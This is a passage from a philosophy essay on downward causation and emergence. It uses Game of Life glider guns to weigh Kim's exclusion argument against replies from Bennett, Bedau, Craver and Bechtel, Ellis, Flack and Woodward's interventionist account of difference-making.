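For the gun, the first answer is probably yes, because a gun with this aim and timing but not these exact cells would still have sent a glider to C. The second situation, in which the cells have exactly this arrangement but do not form a gun, is impossible under Conway's rule. Under some other rule the same arrangement might not be a gun, but then there would be no reason to expect a glider at C. Either way, the second statement does not hold in the sense the test requires, so the gun and its cells do not overdetermine the effect.

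The result is the same if P includes only some of the gun's cells. Those cells could exist without the others, and so without forming a gun, but then no glider would reach C. Bennett makes a similar point about C-fibres, the nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally associate with pain. In a laboratory dish, they could fire without anyone feeling pain, but then they would not make anyone pull a hand away from a stove.

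A dualist, who thinks that special laws connect pains to brain states, can't use this defence. On her view, a small breach of those laws could remove the pain and leave everything physical as it was, so by closure the hand would still move. She also thinks that the pain could occur without the brain state, and if the pain is sufficient for the movement, the hand would move in that case too. Both statements are true, as they are for the assassins. A tight enough connection between the micro facts and the macro property therefore prevents overdetermination, and in the Game of Life that connection could hardly be tighter.

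Bennett's test undermines exclusion as a general principle because it describes cases in which two sufficient causes would not overdetermine their effect. It does not show that the gun is a cause. Bennett says she aims to show that treating a macro property as a cause leads to no contradiction, and that making a positive case for doing so is a separate task. This leaves Kim's other complaint, that M looks dispensable because P can explain everything M was supposed to explain.

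Wilson's account of weak emergence offers an answer to that complaint. If a macro property has some of the causal powers of its base and no others, a single power produces the effect, and both properties have that power. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, agrees that this would avoid overdetermination but argues that gaining the strategy's advantages requires accepting that a power can literally belong to two properties at once.

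### Whether causing a glider means causing its cells

Stage one depends on a tension that Kim sees between two explanations of the same fact, which he illustrates with a lump of bronze. The bronze is yellow now because of its present microstructure, which would make it yellow whatever had happened before. It also seems to be yellow now because it was yellow a moment ago. Since the microstructure is enough by itself, Kim concludes that the earlier colour can matter only by helping to cause the present microstructure.

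Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, denies any tension. The earlier state of a piece of bronze may cause its present colour, but its present microstructure fixes that colour without causing it. The exclusion principle rules out a second sufficient cause, and a micro base does not cause what supervenes on it.

Kim also proposed a broader principle that covers every kind of determination, but Campbell sees no good reason to accept it. Even if we accept it, it rules out a second source of determination only if the two sources are independent. M and P* are not independent, because M supervenes on P and P causes P*.

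Campbell is right that Kim has not found a contradiction. It is consistent to say that the gun causes the glider and the gun's cells cause the glider's cells, but that the gun has no effect on the glider's cells. The position is odd, however, because the glider is just five living cells in a certain arrangement, and it is hard to see how anything could produce that arrangement without affecting any of the cells.

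Campbell's objection works only for macro causes with macro effects. Stage two still applies directly to claims of downward causation, such as Bedau's claim that guns change individual cells or a driver's claim that the jam slowed her car. As Corry observes, nearly everyone who thinks that mental states cause anything already believes in downward causation, since they think that an intention to raise an arm can make the arm go up.

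### Whether the argument proves too much

Mental properties supervene on those of nerve cells, which supervene on chemical properties, which supervene on the properties of atoms and smaller particles. Block argues that if exclusion removes the causal powers of minds, it must also remove those of cells, molecules and atoms. All causal power would then lie at the level of fundamental physics, and biology and chemistry would describe no causes.

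The result is even stranger if there is no fundamental level. Block points out that physicists have not ruled out that matter divides forever, with different properties at each level. Every level would then lose its powers to the one below, and nothing would cause anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing that nobody knows whether cancer has ever killed anyone, because physicists do not know whether there is a lowest level. Everyone should reject the lawyer's argument, and Block thinks the fault lies with exclusion.

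The endless drain threatens the direct argument more than the version with closure. The direct argument requires only that each level supervene on the one below. The closure version requires a level at which every event that has a cause has a sufficient cause at that same level. Chemistry is not such a level, because the radioactive decay of a single atom can break up a molecule. If matter has no lowest level, it may have no closed level either, in which case the closure version does not apply. But if there is a closed lowest level, as most physicists have assumed, Block's first objection still has to be answered.

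One of Kim's two replies is that a property's level depends on what has the property. Socrates' goodness supervenes on his honesty and courage, but all three are properties of Socrates, so they are on one level. Likewise, a person's mental properties supervene on physical properties of that person, so no power passes from the person to his molecules. Block answers that this only redescribes the problem, because Socrates' psychological properties would still lose their powers to his properties as a collection of particles.

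The second, more substantial reply relies on what Kim calls micro-based properties. A property is micro-based if it consists in having certain parts with certain properties, arranged in a certain way. Consisting of five living cells in a glider's arrangement is micro-based, as is consisting of H₂O molecules. Such a property belongs to the whole, but it does not compete with the arrangement of the parts because it is identical with that arrangement. The drain therefore stops wherever such an identity holds.

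These properties can also have powers that no single part has. Kim's example is a one-kilogram vase that falls out of a window and scatters molecules when it hits the pavement. None of the vase's molecules has that mass or could have had that effect. So Kim himself rejects the micro-only thesis if "micro events" means events that involve one part at a time.

Block objects that many properties have more than one kind of micro base. Diamond and glass are both rigid, although diamond is a crystal and glass is not, so rigidity cannot be identical with either arrangement. Kim usually responds to such cases by splitting the property. Jade, for instance, is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and he thinks it would be a mistake to look for scientific laws about jade as such. Block replies that rigidity does not divide so easily, because the same laws of motion apply to a rigid body whatever it is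 made of. Guns in the Game of Life raise the same difficulty, because a person building a computer there could replace one gun with another that has a quite different arrangement of cells, as long as its aim and timing were the same.

If Kim's identities hold, he can avoid the conclusion that chemistry and biology describe no causes. The rigidity of this diamond and the rigidity of that glass would each still have effects. But he has to give up rigidity as a single property that they share and that the laws of motion seem to refer to, and Block is right that he must justify this.

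### Which macro properties keep their powers

Kim has a general method for deciding which macro properties survive, which he calls functional reduction. It has three steps, and he illustrates them with genes:

1. Define the property by what it does. To be a gene is to be whatever passes on characteristics from parents to offspring.
2. Find what does this at the lower level. Biologists discovered that DNA does.
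3. Find a theory at the lower level that explains how it does so.

A glider gun fits the method almost perfectly. A gun is a configuration that repeatedly emits gliders, these cells form such a configuration, and Conway's rule explains how they do it. Kim then applies what he calls the causal inheritance principle. When a system has a functional property because it has a certain micro property, that instance of the functional property has exactly the causal powers of that instance of the micro property. If their powers are the same, he sees no reason to count them as two things.

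On this view, the gun did cause C to come alive. The reason given for treating the gun as distinct from its cells was that other arrangements could also be guns. That is true of the general property of being a gun, but Kim's claim is about this particular gun, which is just these cells in this arrangement.

Kim wrote in 1999 that a property remains predictable even if predicting it takes complex calculations. Bedau's central example of weak emergence, the end of the R pentomino's growth, is therefore not emergent in Kim's sense, and the exclusion argument does not threaten it.

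On this method, the general property no longer counts as a cause. Kim thinks that properties with many different micro bases are too varied in their effects to appear in scientific laws, and he is willing to say that "gun" expresses a useful concept but does not name a single property. He has a point about properties defined entirely by their effects. It hardly explains anything to say that a pill puts people to sleep because it has some property that puts people to sleep, or that the gun emits gliders because it is an emitter of gliders. The real cause seems to be the pill's chemical composition or the gun's arrangement of cells. The point is weaker for rigidity, which has many effects that are not part of its definition.

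Emergent properties in Kim's sense supervene on the micro facts but have no functional definition. They cannot inherit the powers of their bases, so he concludes that they have no causal powers. His most promising candidates are the felt qualities of experience, so his argument implies that how a pain feels has no effect on what anyone does. Closer to Truth's *Kim's Supervenience* quotes his view that these qualities are "functionally irreducible", and Melnyk, in a review of *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough*, notes that Kim's considered position rejects physicalism.

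Strong emergentists have little reason to accept that conclusion. Corry argues that closure counts against emergent causes only if it means that every physical event has a cause traceable to the properties of individual fundamental objects. But strong emergentists deny this, and Kim acknowledged in 1993 that most emergentists would not mind if closure failed. In a related criticism, Welshon (2002) argues in *Emergence, Supervenience, and Realization* that Kim relies on the false assumption that an emergent property can have no powers distinct from those of its base.

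In the altered Game of Life, for example, an emergentist can say that the exceptional law gives the lattice a power of its own, even though the states of the cells suffice for what happens next. Kim's argument cannot show that our world has no such laws.

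## How a pattern could cause changes in its own parts

A whole that changes its own parts seems to change the things that make it what it is. A traffic jam consists of slow cars, so a jam that slows cars would help bring about its own existence. This worry is separate from exclusion, which concerns competition between causes. Kim asked how a higher-level property can influence the parts if those parts are entirely responsible for its presence.

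### At one moment or over time

Suppose that a whole has a certain power at a given moment only because one of its parts has a property P, and that the part has P only because the whole is exercising that power at the same moment. The whole would then have to act before the part has P, but it cannot act until the part has P. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, take this argument from Kim to explain why simultaneous causation between a whole and its parts seems mysterious. For example, a glider exists at step 0 because five particular cells are alive at step 0. If the glider also caused those cells to be alive at step 0, it would have to exist before the cells it consists of were alive.

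Downward causation over time, which philosophers call diachronic, is not circular in this way. The glider at step 0 can help determine which cells are alive at step 1, and those cells make up the glider's next phase. The later glider therefore depends on the earlier one, not on itself. Bedau holds that weakly emergent causes work only in this way. In his view, a macro cause can affect the conditions for its own survival, but it "cannot alter the conditions from which it arose".

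In *Kim on Emergence*, Shoemaker (2002) reaches the same conclusion about properties that are emergent in a stronger sense. On his account, the parts have latent powers besides the ones they ordinarily show. Similarly, cells in the altered Game of Life could have a power to come alive that appears only inside a complete lattice. If such powers belong to the parts, a complete list of the micro facts includes them, and those facts still suffice for what happens next.

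The time gap between cause and effect avoids circularity, but the exclusion argument still applies. The cells at step 0 are sufficient to cause the state of every cell at step 1, whether or not the glider is also a cause.

### The glider gun and cell 17

Bedau picks out one cell in the path of the gliders from his 46-step gun and calls it cell 17. By his account, it comes alive when a glider first touches it, stays alive for three more steps, and then stays dead for 42 steps until the next glider arrives. He says the gun clearly causes this repeating pattern.

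His count is slightly off, though this does not affect the argument. In the earlier diagram of a glider, the cell in the third row and third column is alive at steps 0 to 3, dead at steps 4 to 6, and alive again at step 7. Every cell that a glider crosses is alive for one extra step like this, after a gap of one or three steps. Cell 17 should therefore be alive for five steps in every 46.

Bedau thinks that anyone who accepts ordinary macro causes has already accepted downward causation. If a rock cracks a window, one molecular bond in the glass was the first to break, and the rock caused that bond to break. He takes it to be uncontroversial that a wave can dislodge a grain of sand or a traffic jam can slow a car, and he defends weakly emergent causes by arguing that they are a kind of ordinary macro cause. Waves and traffic jams are probably weakly emergent themselves.

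A defender of the micro-only thesis would reject the first step, because she thinks only the water molecules dislodge the grain. The two steps show only that weak emergence adds no new difficulty to macro causation. To argue that macro causation was free of difficulty to begin with, Bedau relies on his replies to three objections.

He answers the charge of circularity by pointing out that the effects come after their causes. The gun at one step affects cell 17 many steps later.

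The second objection is that a macro cause could make a difference only by breaking the micro laws. If the micro causes would have produced the same event anyway, the macro cause looks irrelevant. If they would have produced a different event, the macro cause must have overridden them. Bedau replies that the glider gun acts through the micro laws. When a glider brings cell 17 to life, exactly three of the cell's neighbours are alive, as Conway's rule requires.

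The third objection is exclusion, the claim that micro causes leave a macro cause no causal role. Bedau replies that a weakly emergent cause is nothing more than many micro causes added together and repeated over time. The gun is not separate from its cells, so they cannot be rival causes of cell 17 coming to life.

### What the identity reply costs

If the gun is nothing but its cells and what they do, it has no power beyond theirs. Its power to bring cell 17 to life is the power of many cells acting on their neighbours, step after step. Bedau accepts this because he holds that causal fundamentalism is true of all weakly emergent phenomena. The gun does cause changes in cell 17, but the micro-level facts suffice for each one.

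He and a defender of the micro-only thesis then have little left to disagree about. If the firing of the gun is a large collection of micro events, the defender can agree that it caused cell 17 to come alive. She only has to give up the claim that such statements are just a manner of speaking.

Bedau describes the relation between macro and micro causes in two ways that are not equivalent. In one place he says the macro cause is "identical with" the combined micro causes, and in others he says they constitute it. Many philosophers say that a lump of clay constitutes a statue without being identical to it, because squashing would destroy the statue but not the lump. If the cells only constitute the gun in this sense, the gun and its cells are two things, and Bedau needs a further answer to the exclusion problem, such as Bennett's argument that the two causes do not overdetermine their effect.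 If the gun is identical to its cells, the exclusion problem does not arise, but the gun contributes nothing of its own.

Like Kim's identities, this identity holds only for a particular gun, not for the general property of being a gun. Bedau therefore looks for the autonomy of the macro level in explanations that mention guns in general, and does not claim that a gun has extra powers.

### Gershenson's two statements

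Gershenson has both denied and affirmed that higher levels cause changes at lower ones. In their 2003 paper, Gershenson and Heylighen distinguish what a thing is for a particular observer from what it is in itself. One person may describe a cell as a bunch of molecules and another as a living structure, but both are describing the same cell. Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that it is inaccurate to say that one level causes changes at another, whether upward or downward. Someone who observes certain conditions at one level can expect certain properties at the other, which they describe as "correlation, but not actual causation".

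In *Emergence in artificial life*, published nineteen years later, Gershenson says that information has a downward causal effect on matter and energy. His example is money. People excavate a mountain because they have agreed to value a mineral under it. The digging violates no law of physics, but nobody could predict from those laws alone that people would value the mineral. He adds that money can lose value while the molecules of a banknote stay the same.

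The banknote example shows that the value of money does not supervene on the note alone. Like the price of the copied El Greco, it depends on facts elsewhere, including what people believe and what sellers will accept. If the micro facts cover everyone who uses the money, they also fix its value, and nothing in the example suggests they would be insufficient for the digging. The laws of physics alone do not predict a mine, just as Conway's rule alone does not predict a glider, because a prediction also needs a starting arrangement.

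The two statements are compatible if the first concerns a single moment and the second concerns change over time. The value people place on a mineral does not cause the beliefs and habits that now give it that value, but it can cause people to dig for it next year. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life*, a review by Gershenson and colleagues, says that the higher scale "constrains and promotes observables at the lower scale", which fits this reading.

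In the later paper, Gershenson writes that downward causation is simply the effect of a change of scale. He says that in the Game of Life, one can describe gliders as emerging from the cells' rule, or the cells' states as emerging from a glider's movement. This is a point about inference, since anyone who knows where a glider is can work out which cells are alive. This part of the later paper agrees with the 2003 paper but doesn't support the claim that money moves matter.

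He also writes that downward causation can change the axioms of our theories, but gliders don't change the rule of Conway's Game of Life. A new tax may change how people behave and force an economist to revise a model, but that is no reason to think the particles in people's bodies obey different laws.

### Causes within a level, composition between levels

Craver and Bechtel try to preserve ordinary talk of wholes affecting their parts while denying that any causation runs between levels. They count one thing as being at a lower level than another only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. A virus that kills a general is far smaller than she is, but it is not at a lower level because it is not one of her components, so it can kill her without any causation between levels.

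By this standard, cell 17 is a poor example of a whole changing its own parts. The cell belongs briefly to each passing glider but never to the gun, so the gun's effect on it is a case of one thing affecting another of a very different size, as when a spark destroys a building or an army tramples a plant. A better example is a cell inside the gun that goes through a cycle of changes, helping return the gun to its original arrangement every 46 steps.

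For cases like this, Craver and Bechtel propose that causation operates within a level and that the relation between levels is constitution. In one of their examples, a man called Hal starts a game of tennis, and his muscle cells begin to use more glucose:

1. Nerve signals make his muscles contract.
2. Contraction uses up ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, and turns it into ADP.
3. The extra ADP allows the last stages in the breakdown of glucose to go ahead.
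4. This allows the earlier stages to go ahead too, so the cells process more glucose.

Each of these steps is ordinary cause and effect within a level. The activity of nerves and muscles is also part of playing tennis, so "Playing tennis changed his cells" is acceptable shorthand, but the game does not affect the cells beyond what the nerves and muscles do. Similarly, a glider gun is made up of cells that act on their neighbours.

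Craver and Bechtel give several reasons for not simply calling the relation between levels causal. One is that causes and effects are normally distinct. Craver and Bechtel quote the philosopher David Lewis's remark that speaking a whole sentence does not cause someone to speak its first half. Causation also usually runs one way. The height of the sun determines the length of a shadow, but not the other way round. Wholes and parts, however, depend on each other. Neuroscientists can stimulate part of a brain and see the person's behaviour change, or give the person a task and see activity change in parts of the brain. We should expect this two-way dependence if a change in the whole simply is a change in some of its parts.

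These reasons are strong when applied to a single moment but weaker when applied to causation over time. The gun at step 0 and the state of one of its cells at step 10 are distinct events, and the second does not influence the first. Two-way dependence over time is also common among ordinary causes. For example, a rise in foxes reduces the number of rabbits, and the shortage of rabbits later reduces the number of foxes. Craver and Bechtel say that none of their arguments is decisive.

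They assume that lower-level mechanisms fully explain every higher-level cause, so the micro facts still suffice on their account. They also assume, without argument, that higher-level causes exist. Their analysis therefore removes the mystery from downward causation but does not answer Kim's question of whether the higher-level cause does anything that the mechanism does not.

### Wholes as constraints

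Many scientists say that a whole constrains its parts. For example, a heated fluid may form rolling currents called convection cells. Ross McKenzie's review *Emergence* notes that their existence and nature depend on how the fluid interacts with the walls of its container. A list of facts about the fluid alone would therefore be incomplete, but a longer list could include the walls, which also consist of molecules.

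The mathematician George Ellis makes a much stronger claim. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, assigns each level an "effective theory", a rule that reliably connects starting conditions at that level with outcomes at the same level. A higher level can influence a lower one by imposing a constraint C on its rule T:

outcome at the lower level = T(C)[starting state at the lower level]

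If C varies with something at the higher level, such as the goal of a control system, the lower-level rule alone does not determine the outcome. Ellis infers that only the levels together are causally closed. One of his examples is the COVID-19 pandemic, which grounded thousands of flights and so affected the billions of atoms in the aircraft. In *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020), he says that the lowest-level state at a given time fixes the higher levels at that time, but not at later times.

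Unlike Bedau, and unlike Craver and Bechtel, Ellis therefore denies that the micro facts suffice. His pandemic example shows only that nobody could predict the movements of an aircraft's atoms from those atoms alone, because people decide whether the aircraft flies. Those people are also made of atoms, so the example leaves open whether a complete list of micro facts would be enough.

One of Ellis's two further arguments concerns symmetry. The basic laws of physics are the same in every direction, but a crystal is not, and he concludes that one cannot derive the crystal's behaviour from those laws in a strictly bottom-up way. This argument leaves out the arrangement of the parts, which is as much a micro-level fact as the laws are. In the Game of Life, Conway's rule is the same for all four sides of the grid, yet a glider travels towards one corner because its cells have a lopsided arrangement.

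The other argument is that chance events inside biological cells leave higher levels free to select the outcomes they need. If selection means that some chance variations survive and others disappear, as in evolution, the micro facts are still enough to account for what happens, because they include the outcomes of chance events. If it means that the higher level changes the odds given by the micro laws, the parts no longer follow those laws. That would be strong emergence, and nobody has yet found the kind of evidence it would need.

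Some of the top-down causation Ellis describes is compatible with micro-determination. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) restates his first type in terms of dynamics that "mesh", so that higher-level facts alone determine the higher-level outcome. Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grainings also have this feature, and the micro rule determines everything that happens in them.

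Lawhead, in *Self-Organization, Emergence, and Constraint in Complex Natural Systems*, gives a much simpler example of a constraint, which he takes from the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam. Three bits can each be on (1) or off (0), but an odd number must be on. The allowed states are 001, 010, 100 and 111. Each bit is on in half of these states, and every combination of values for any two bits occurs exactly once. Examining the bits singly or in pairs would therefore reveal no sign of a constraint, yet any two bits determine the third. Lawhead argues that the state of the whole thus helps determine the states of its parts.

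A simple mechanism can produce this constraint without any influence from the whole. Suppose we toss a coin for each of the first two bits, then turn the third on if they match and off if they differ. We would get the same four states by tossing coins for the last two bits and setting the first by the same rule. So we can't tell from the constraint which bit depended on the others, and Lawhead agrees that it makes no sense to ask which bit's state the constraint caused. The constraint describes a pattern in the possible states, and we still have to find out what produces that pattern.

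Some formal definitions of downward causation measure this kind of joint dependence. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) takes the information that the whole system's present state gives about one part's next state, then subtracts what each part gives separately. If two bits are set at random and a third turns on exactly when they match, the whole gives one bit of information about the third and each part alone gives none, so the score for downward causation is one bit. *Reconciling emergences* uses a related definition, under which a feature of the whole must predict something about a part's future that no single part predicts.

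Both definitions identify parts that really do act together. But a rule that connects one bit with two others is still a micro rule, like Conway's rule, which connects a cell with its eight neighbours. A positive score shows that the parts do not act separately, but a micro-level account does not require them to.

### Animals that keep track of their group

A cell in the Game of Life responds only to its neighbours and has no information about the gun or glider it belongs to. Flack (2017), in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism*, describes a society of macaques whose members do have information about their group as a whole, and this information affects what they do.

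When repeated fights lead a monkey to conclude that another is much stronger, it begins to give that monkey a signal of subordination. Each signal summarises a history of fights. The weaker monkey signals during peaceful encounters, so the other is less likely to mistake the signal for submission in a single fight. The monkeys also seem to keep rough track of how many signals they receive and from whom, and Flack argues that they use this to estimate their own power. She defines power as the degree of consensus in the group that an individual can win fights.

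Power changes more slowly than the results of fights, so it is a better guide to how harmful an encounter is likely to be. This affects how the monkeys behave. When a few individuals have far more power than the rest, for example, they can break up other monkeys' fights because nobody challenges them. An earlier paper by Flack, *Multiple time-scales and the developmental dynamics of social systems*, compares power to proteins, which last longer than the RNA molecules cells use to make them and so average out faster, noisier activity.

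Flack speaks of downward causation when individuals adjust their behaviour to estimates of a group-level property. In the weak form, which she calls apparent, only a few individuals need do so, and their estimates may be wrong. The strong form, which she calls effective, requires more:

- The property predicts the future state of the group and survives small disturbances.
- Nearly all individuals use estimates of it, and their estimates largely agree.
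- As the estimates converge, the behaviour of individuals and the group-level property carry more information about each other.

The micro facts suffice here too, if they include what each monkey remembers. Flack says her account respects materialism because the components are "doing the work", and she leaves open whether it meets strict definitions of causation. A monkey acts on its own estimate of the group's consensus, even if that estimate is wrong. It formed the estimate from signals that other monkeys gave it, and the actual consensus influences it only through those signals.

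This case still differs from the glider gun. Suppose a driver hears on the radio about a jam ahead and takes another road. A chain of physical events connects the stationary cars to the sound she hears, and those events are enough to explain why she changed route. But she would have taken the other road no matter which cars were in the jam, so most of the details in that chain made no difference to her decision. The philosopher James Woodward bases a defence of downward causation on facts like this.

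## Causes as difference-makers, and when the macro level makes the difference

The driver who heard about the jam on the radio would have changed her route no matter which cars were in it. Bedau bases his main argument for the autonomy of the macro level on facts like this. He needs such an argument because he accepts that a glider gun has no causal power beyond that of its cells.

### Two streams of gliders

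Bedau imagines an irregular collection of blinkers, still lifes and unsettled debris that contains no glider gun but happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders along one path. The history of the cells involved fully explains the stream, and in his view any autonomy the stream has depends only on what people can work out.

A glider gun can emit an identical stream. The histories of its cells also explain the gliders, but they don't show that guns with quite different arrangements of cells would have produced the same stream. They also don't show that this gun would still have produced it if something had destroyed its first six gliders, because it would have emitted six more.

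Bedau makes the same point about the slime in 2-2 Life. He started two runs from patterns of 30 living cells that differed only in the position of one cell, and after 50 steps the two slimes looked much alike. Almost any other starting pattern that is dense enough also grows into slime, but the history of the cells in a single run does not show this.

His third example is a transit strike that puts so many extra cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late. One could explain why each person was late by listing the cars that blocked her and how each came to be there. But the strike raised the density of traffic above a critical level, so a different set of cars would also have made everyone late.

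Bedau calls such cases robust weak emergence. Each is part of a macro regularity that holds across an indefinite variety of micro arrangements, and he takes this as evidence of objective structure at the macro level.

The gun is the least convincing of the three examples. Bedau says its stream would survive many changes to the gun as long as the result was still a gun of the same kind, which is close to saying that the gliders would still come as long as something emitted them. Other irregular collections could have emitted the accidental stream, too. Unlike those collections, the gun returns to its original arrangement every 46 steps, so one explanation covers all its gliders. This also makes its future easy to derive, because anyone who has simulated one cycle can calculate how many gliders it will have emitted after a million steps.

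The slime and the traffic jam are better examples. Slime depends on the density of living cells and lateness on the density of cars, and density is a macro quantity that we define without reference to either outcome.

Bedau reports an objection from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that macro regularities in the Game of Life reduce to micro ones because they are logical or mathematical constructions out of them. Bedau replies that the arrangements that count as guns are too varied to share a micro-level description. Fodor is right that the micro facts determine which altered arrangements would still produce the stream, since those facts include the rule, and anyone who knows the rule can apply it to any arrangement to find out. But a record of one run does not contain these results, and nobody could summarise them without a term like "gun", so Bedau is right on both of those points.

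### Producing an effect and making a difference to it

Whether these facts bear on causation depends on what a cause is. On one view, a cause produces its effect through a process connecting them, as when influence passes from cell to cell in the Game of Life. On another, a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect, so if the cause had been different, the effect would have been different too.

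Something can help to produce an effect without making a difference to whether it occurs, and can make a difference without producing anything. When two bullets reach a man's heart at the same instant, each helps to produce his death, but neither makes a difference to whether he dies. The glider gun brings cell C, thirty cells away, to life at step 200, but C would have stayed dead if an eater had been in the way. The absence of an eater therefore makes a difference to whether C comes to life, although an absent pattern produces nothing.

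Rellihan (2024) reports in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation* that Kim told defenders of difference-making that the mind has a causal role worth caring about only if it produces its effects. One of Kim's reasons was that difference-making is too easy to come by, and he may have had cases like the missing eater in mind.

James Woodward has developed the difference-making view in most detail, under the name interventionism. Baumgartner's *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* quotes the definition from Woodward's 2003 book. Causes and effects are variables, features that can take different values. A variable X is a cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of its values, while variables not on the route from X to Y stay fixed.

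Rellihan gives an example of why the other variables must stay fixed. Birth-control pills may raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises it. If the two effects cancel out, taking the pill makes no overall difference to the risk, and its direct effect appears only when pregnancy is held constant.

An intervention I on X with respect to Y has to meet four conditions:

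- I causes X.
- I overrides the other causes of X, so that X depends on I alone.
- I affects Y only through X.
- I is statistically independent of every other cause of Y that acts by a route that avoids X.

In an ideal drug trial, a coin toss meets all four conditions. It determines who takes the drug whatever the patients would have preferred, it affects their recovery only through the drug, and it has no connection with their age or diet. Woodward wants to explain what causal claims imply about experiments, including ones nobody could carry out. He does not claim to define causation in non-causal terms, since an intervention is itself a cause.

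Because causes are variables, Woodward has a quick answer to the worry about wholes that act on their own parts. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he points out that a cell membrane is a thing and so cannot be a cause, but the voltage across it can be, and in a nerve cell that voltage affects the channels in the membrane. He counts this as downward causation because the voltage belongs to the whole membrane and the channels are parts of it. For the gun, the two variables are whether a gun with a certain aim and timing is present and whether C is alive at step 200. Removing the gun changes whether C is alive at that step, so the gun's presence seems to qualify as a cause.

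### Scarlet targets and red ones

The gun's exact arrangement of cells also seems to qualify, which raises the question of which of the two to cite. In Stephen Yablo's 1992 example, a pigeon that pecks only at red targets sees a scarlet one and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at crimson. Yablo proposes that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to account for it but no more specific. "Scarlet" is too specific, and "coloured" is not specific enough because the pigeon ignores green.

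Proportionality matters because macro properties are multiply realisable, meaning that many different micro arrangements can produce the same macro property. A target can be any of several shades and still be red, and a road can reach the critical density with any of countless sets of cars. If the effect would have been the same under all of them, citing the particular arrangement is too specific, just as citing scarlet is when any shade of red would have had the same effect.

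The proportionality standard can also favor causes described at too high a level. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism recommends explanations at either too low a level or so high a level that they are "virtually vacuous". The property of being something that will bring C to life at step 200 is perfectly proportional to C's coming alive at step 200, but it doesn't explain why C comes alive then.

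Woodward's condition of independent fixability excludes this example. It requires that it be possible to set each variable to any of its values whatever the values of the others. Nobody could make it true that something will bring C to life at step 200 while keeping C dead at that step, so the two variables are not distinct enough to be cause and effect.

Rellihan argues that the same condition disqualifies many of the properties that interventionists hoped to defend. According to functionalism, a mental property such as pain consists in having some state with certain typical causes and effects, so it is not distinct from those effects. Similarly, if being a gun consists in emitting gliders, the gun cannot cause its gliders to be emitted, which is what Bedau used it to explain. It can still cause C to come alive, because C's state is not part of that definition and an eater could keep C dead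 while the gun went on firing.

### When a macro cause excludes its own realiser

Kim argued that a sufficient micro cause excludes a macro cause. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies (2008) show that if causes are difference-makers, such a principle holds in some cases and fails in others. In some cases the macro property instead excludes its micro realiser as a cause.

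They count a property as making a difference to an effect if the effect would occur with the property present and would not occur with it absent. In Bedau's example, traffic density meets both conditions, so it makes a difference. The office workers were late because density was above the critical level, and below that level they would have arrived on time. The exact set of cars meets only the first condition, so it does not make a difference. Without that set, there would most likely have been one that differed by a car or two, and everyone would still have been late.

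With the glider gun, the result depends on how much the micro realiser includes. Suppose the realiser is the exact state of all 160,801 cells that could affect C by step 200. The smallest departure from that state is a change in one cell, and most of these cells are well away from the gun. A single extra living cell with at least two dead cells between it and every other living cell dies at the next step without affecting anything. C would still come alive, so the exact state of the whole region makes no difference in List and Menzies's sense, but the presence of the gun does.

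If the realiser is only the gun's own cells, the smallest departure is a change inside the gun, which may well break it, because patterns in the Game of Life can be very fragile. For example, removing the middle cell from the bottom row of a glider, in the phase shown at step 0 of the earlier diagram, leaves two living cells after one step and none after two. If a change inside the gun stops it from firing, C stays dead, so the exact arrangement and the gun both make a difference. A macro cause therefore excludes its realiser only if the effect would survive small changes in how the macro property is realised. The traffic jam meets this condition, but the gun may not.

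This result is consistent with causal closure, which requires only that micro events have sufficient micro causes. The exact state of the 160,801 cells is sufficient for C's coming alive, whether or not it makes a difference in List and Menzies's sense. In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake separates two exclusion principles. On the first, a sufficient cause rules out any distinct cause that supervenes on it, and on the second, a property and its supervenience base cannot both cause the same effect. Because closure provides sufficient causes, it leads directly to Kim's conclusion only when combined with the first principle. Anyone who thinks that causes are difference-makers has little reason to accept that principle.

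Woodward makes a weaker claim than List and Menzies. On his definition, a variable is a cause as long as some change in it would change the effect, and some changes in the gun's cells obviously would. He therefore counts both the arrangement and the gun as causes, and neither excludes the other.

### When further detail makes no difference

If both levels contain causes, the macro level needs some other claim to autonomy. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, bases it on what he calls conditional irrelevance. Let U be a macro variable, L the micro variable that realises it and E the effect. L is conditionally irrelevant to E, given U, if changes in L can affect E but make no difference to it once U is fixed. In symbols, where E(l) is the value that E would have if an intervention set L to l:

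E(l) = E(l′) whenever l and l′ give U the same value

Woodward's standard example is a gas. Countless arrangements of its molecules have the same temperature, and once the temperature is fixed, the particular arrangement makes almost no further difference to the pressure. Similarly, chemists can ignore most of what happens inside an atomic nucleus, because the nucleus affects chemical behaviour mainly through its mass and charge.

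Conditional irrelevance is a much stronger condition than multiple realisability, which requires only that more than one micro state give the same macro value. Total cholesterol is multiply realisable but fails conditional irrelevance. In a simplified example that Woodward takes from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, one of which promotes heart disease while the other prevents it. Raising the total by ten units could help or harm a patient, depending on which kind goes up. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward denies that a macro variable is a cause at all if its effect depends in this way on how it is realised.

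The same test applies to the gun. Let U be the presence of a gun with a particular aim and timing, which someone can establish by studying the gun without looking at C. U and the effect stay the same if we add the extra cell that dies at once, or if we replace the gun with a differently built one that has the same aim and timing.

Adding an eater between the gun and C, however, keeps C dead, even though the gun is still there with the same aim and timing. The condition therefore holds only if the path is clear. This is a smaller concession than it looks, because Woodward requires a uniform effect only within some range of background circumstances. Striking a match causes it to light, for example, even though it would not light under water.

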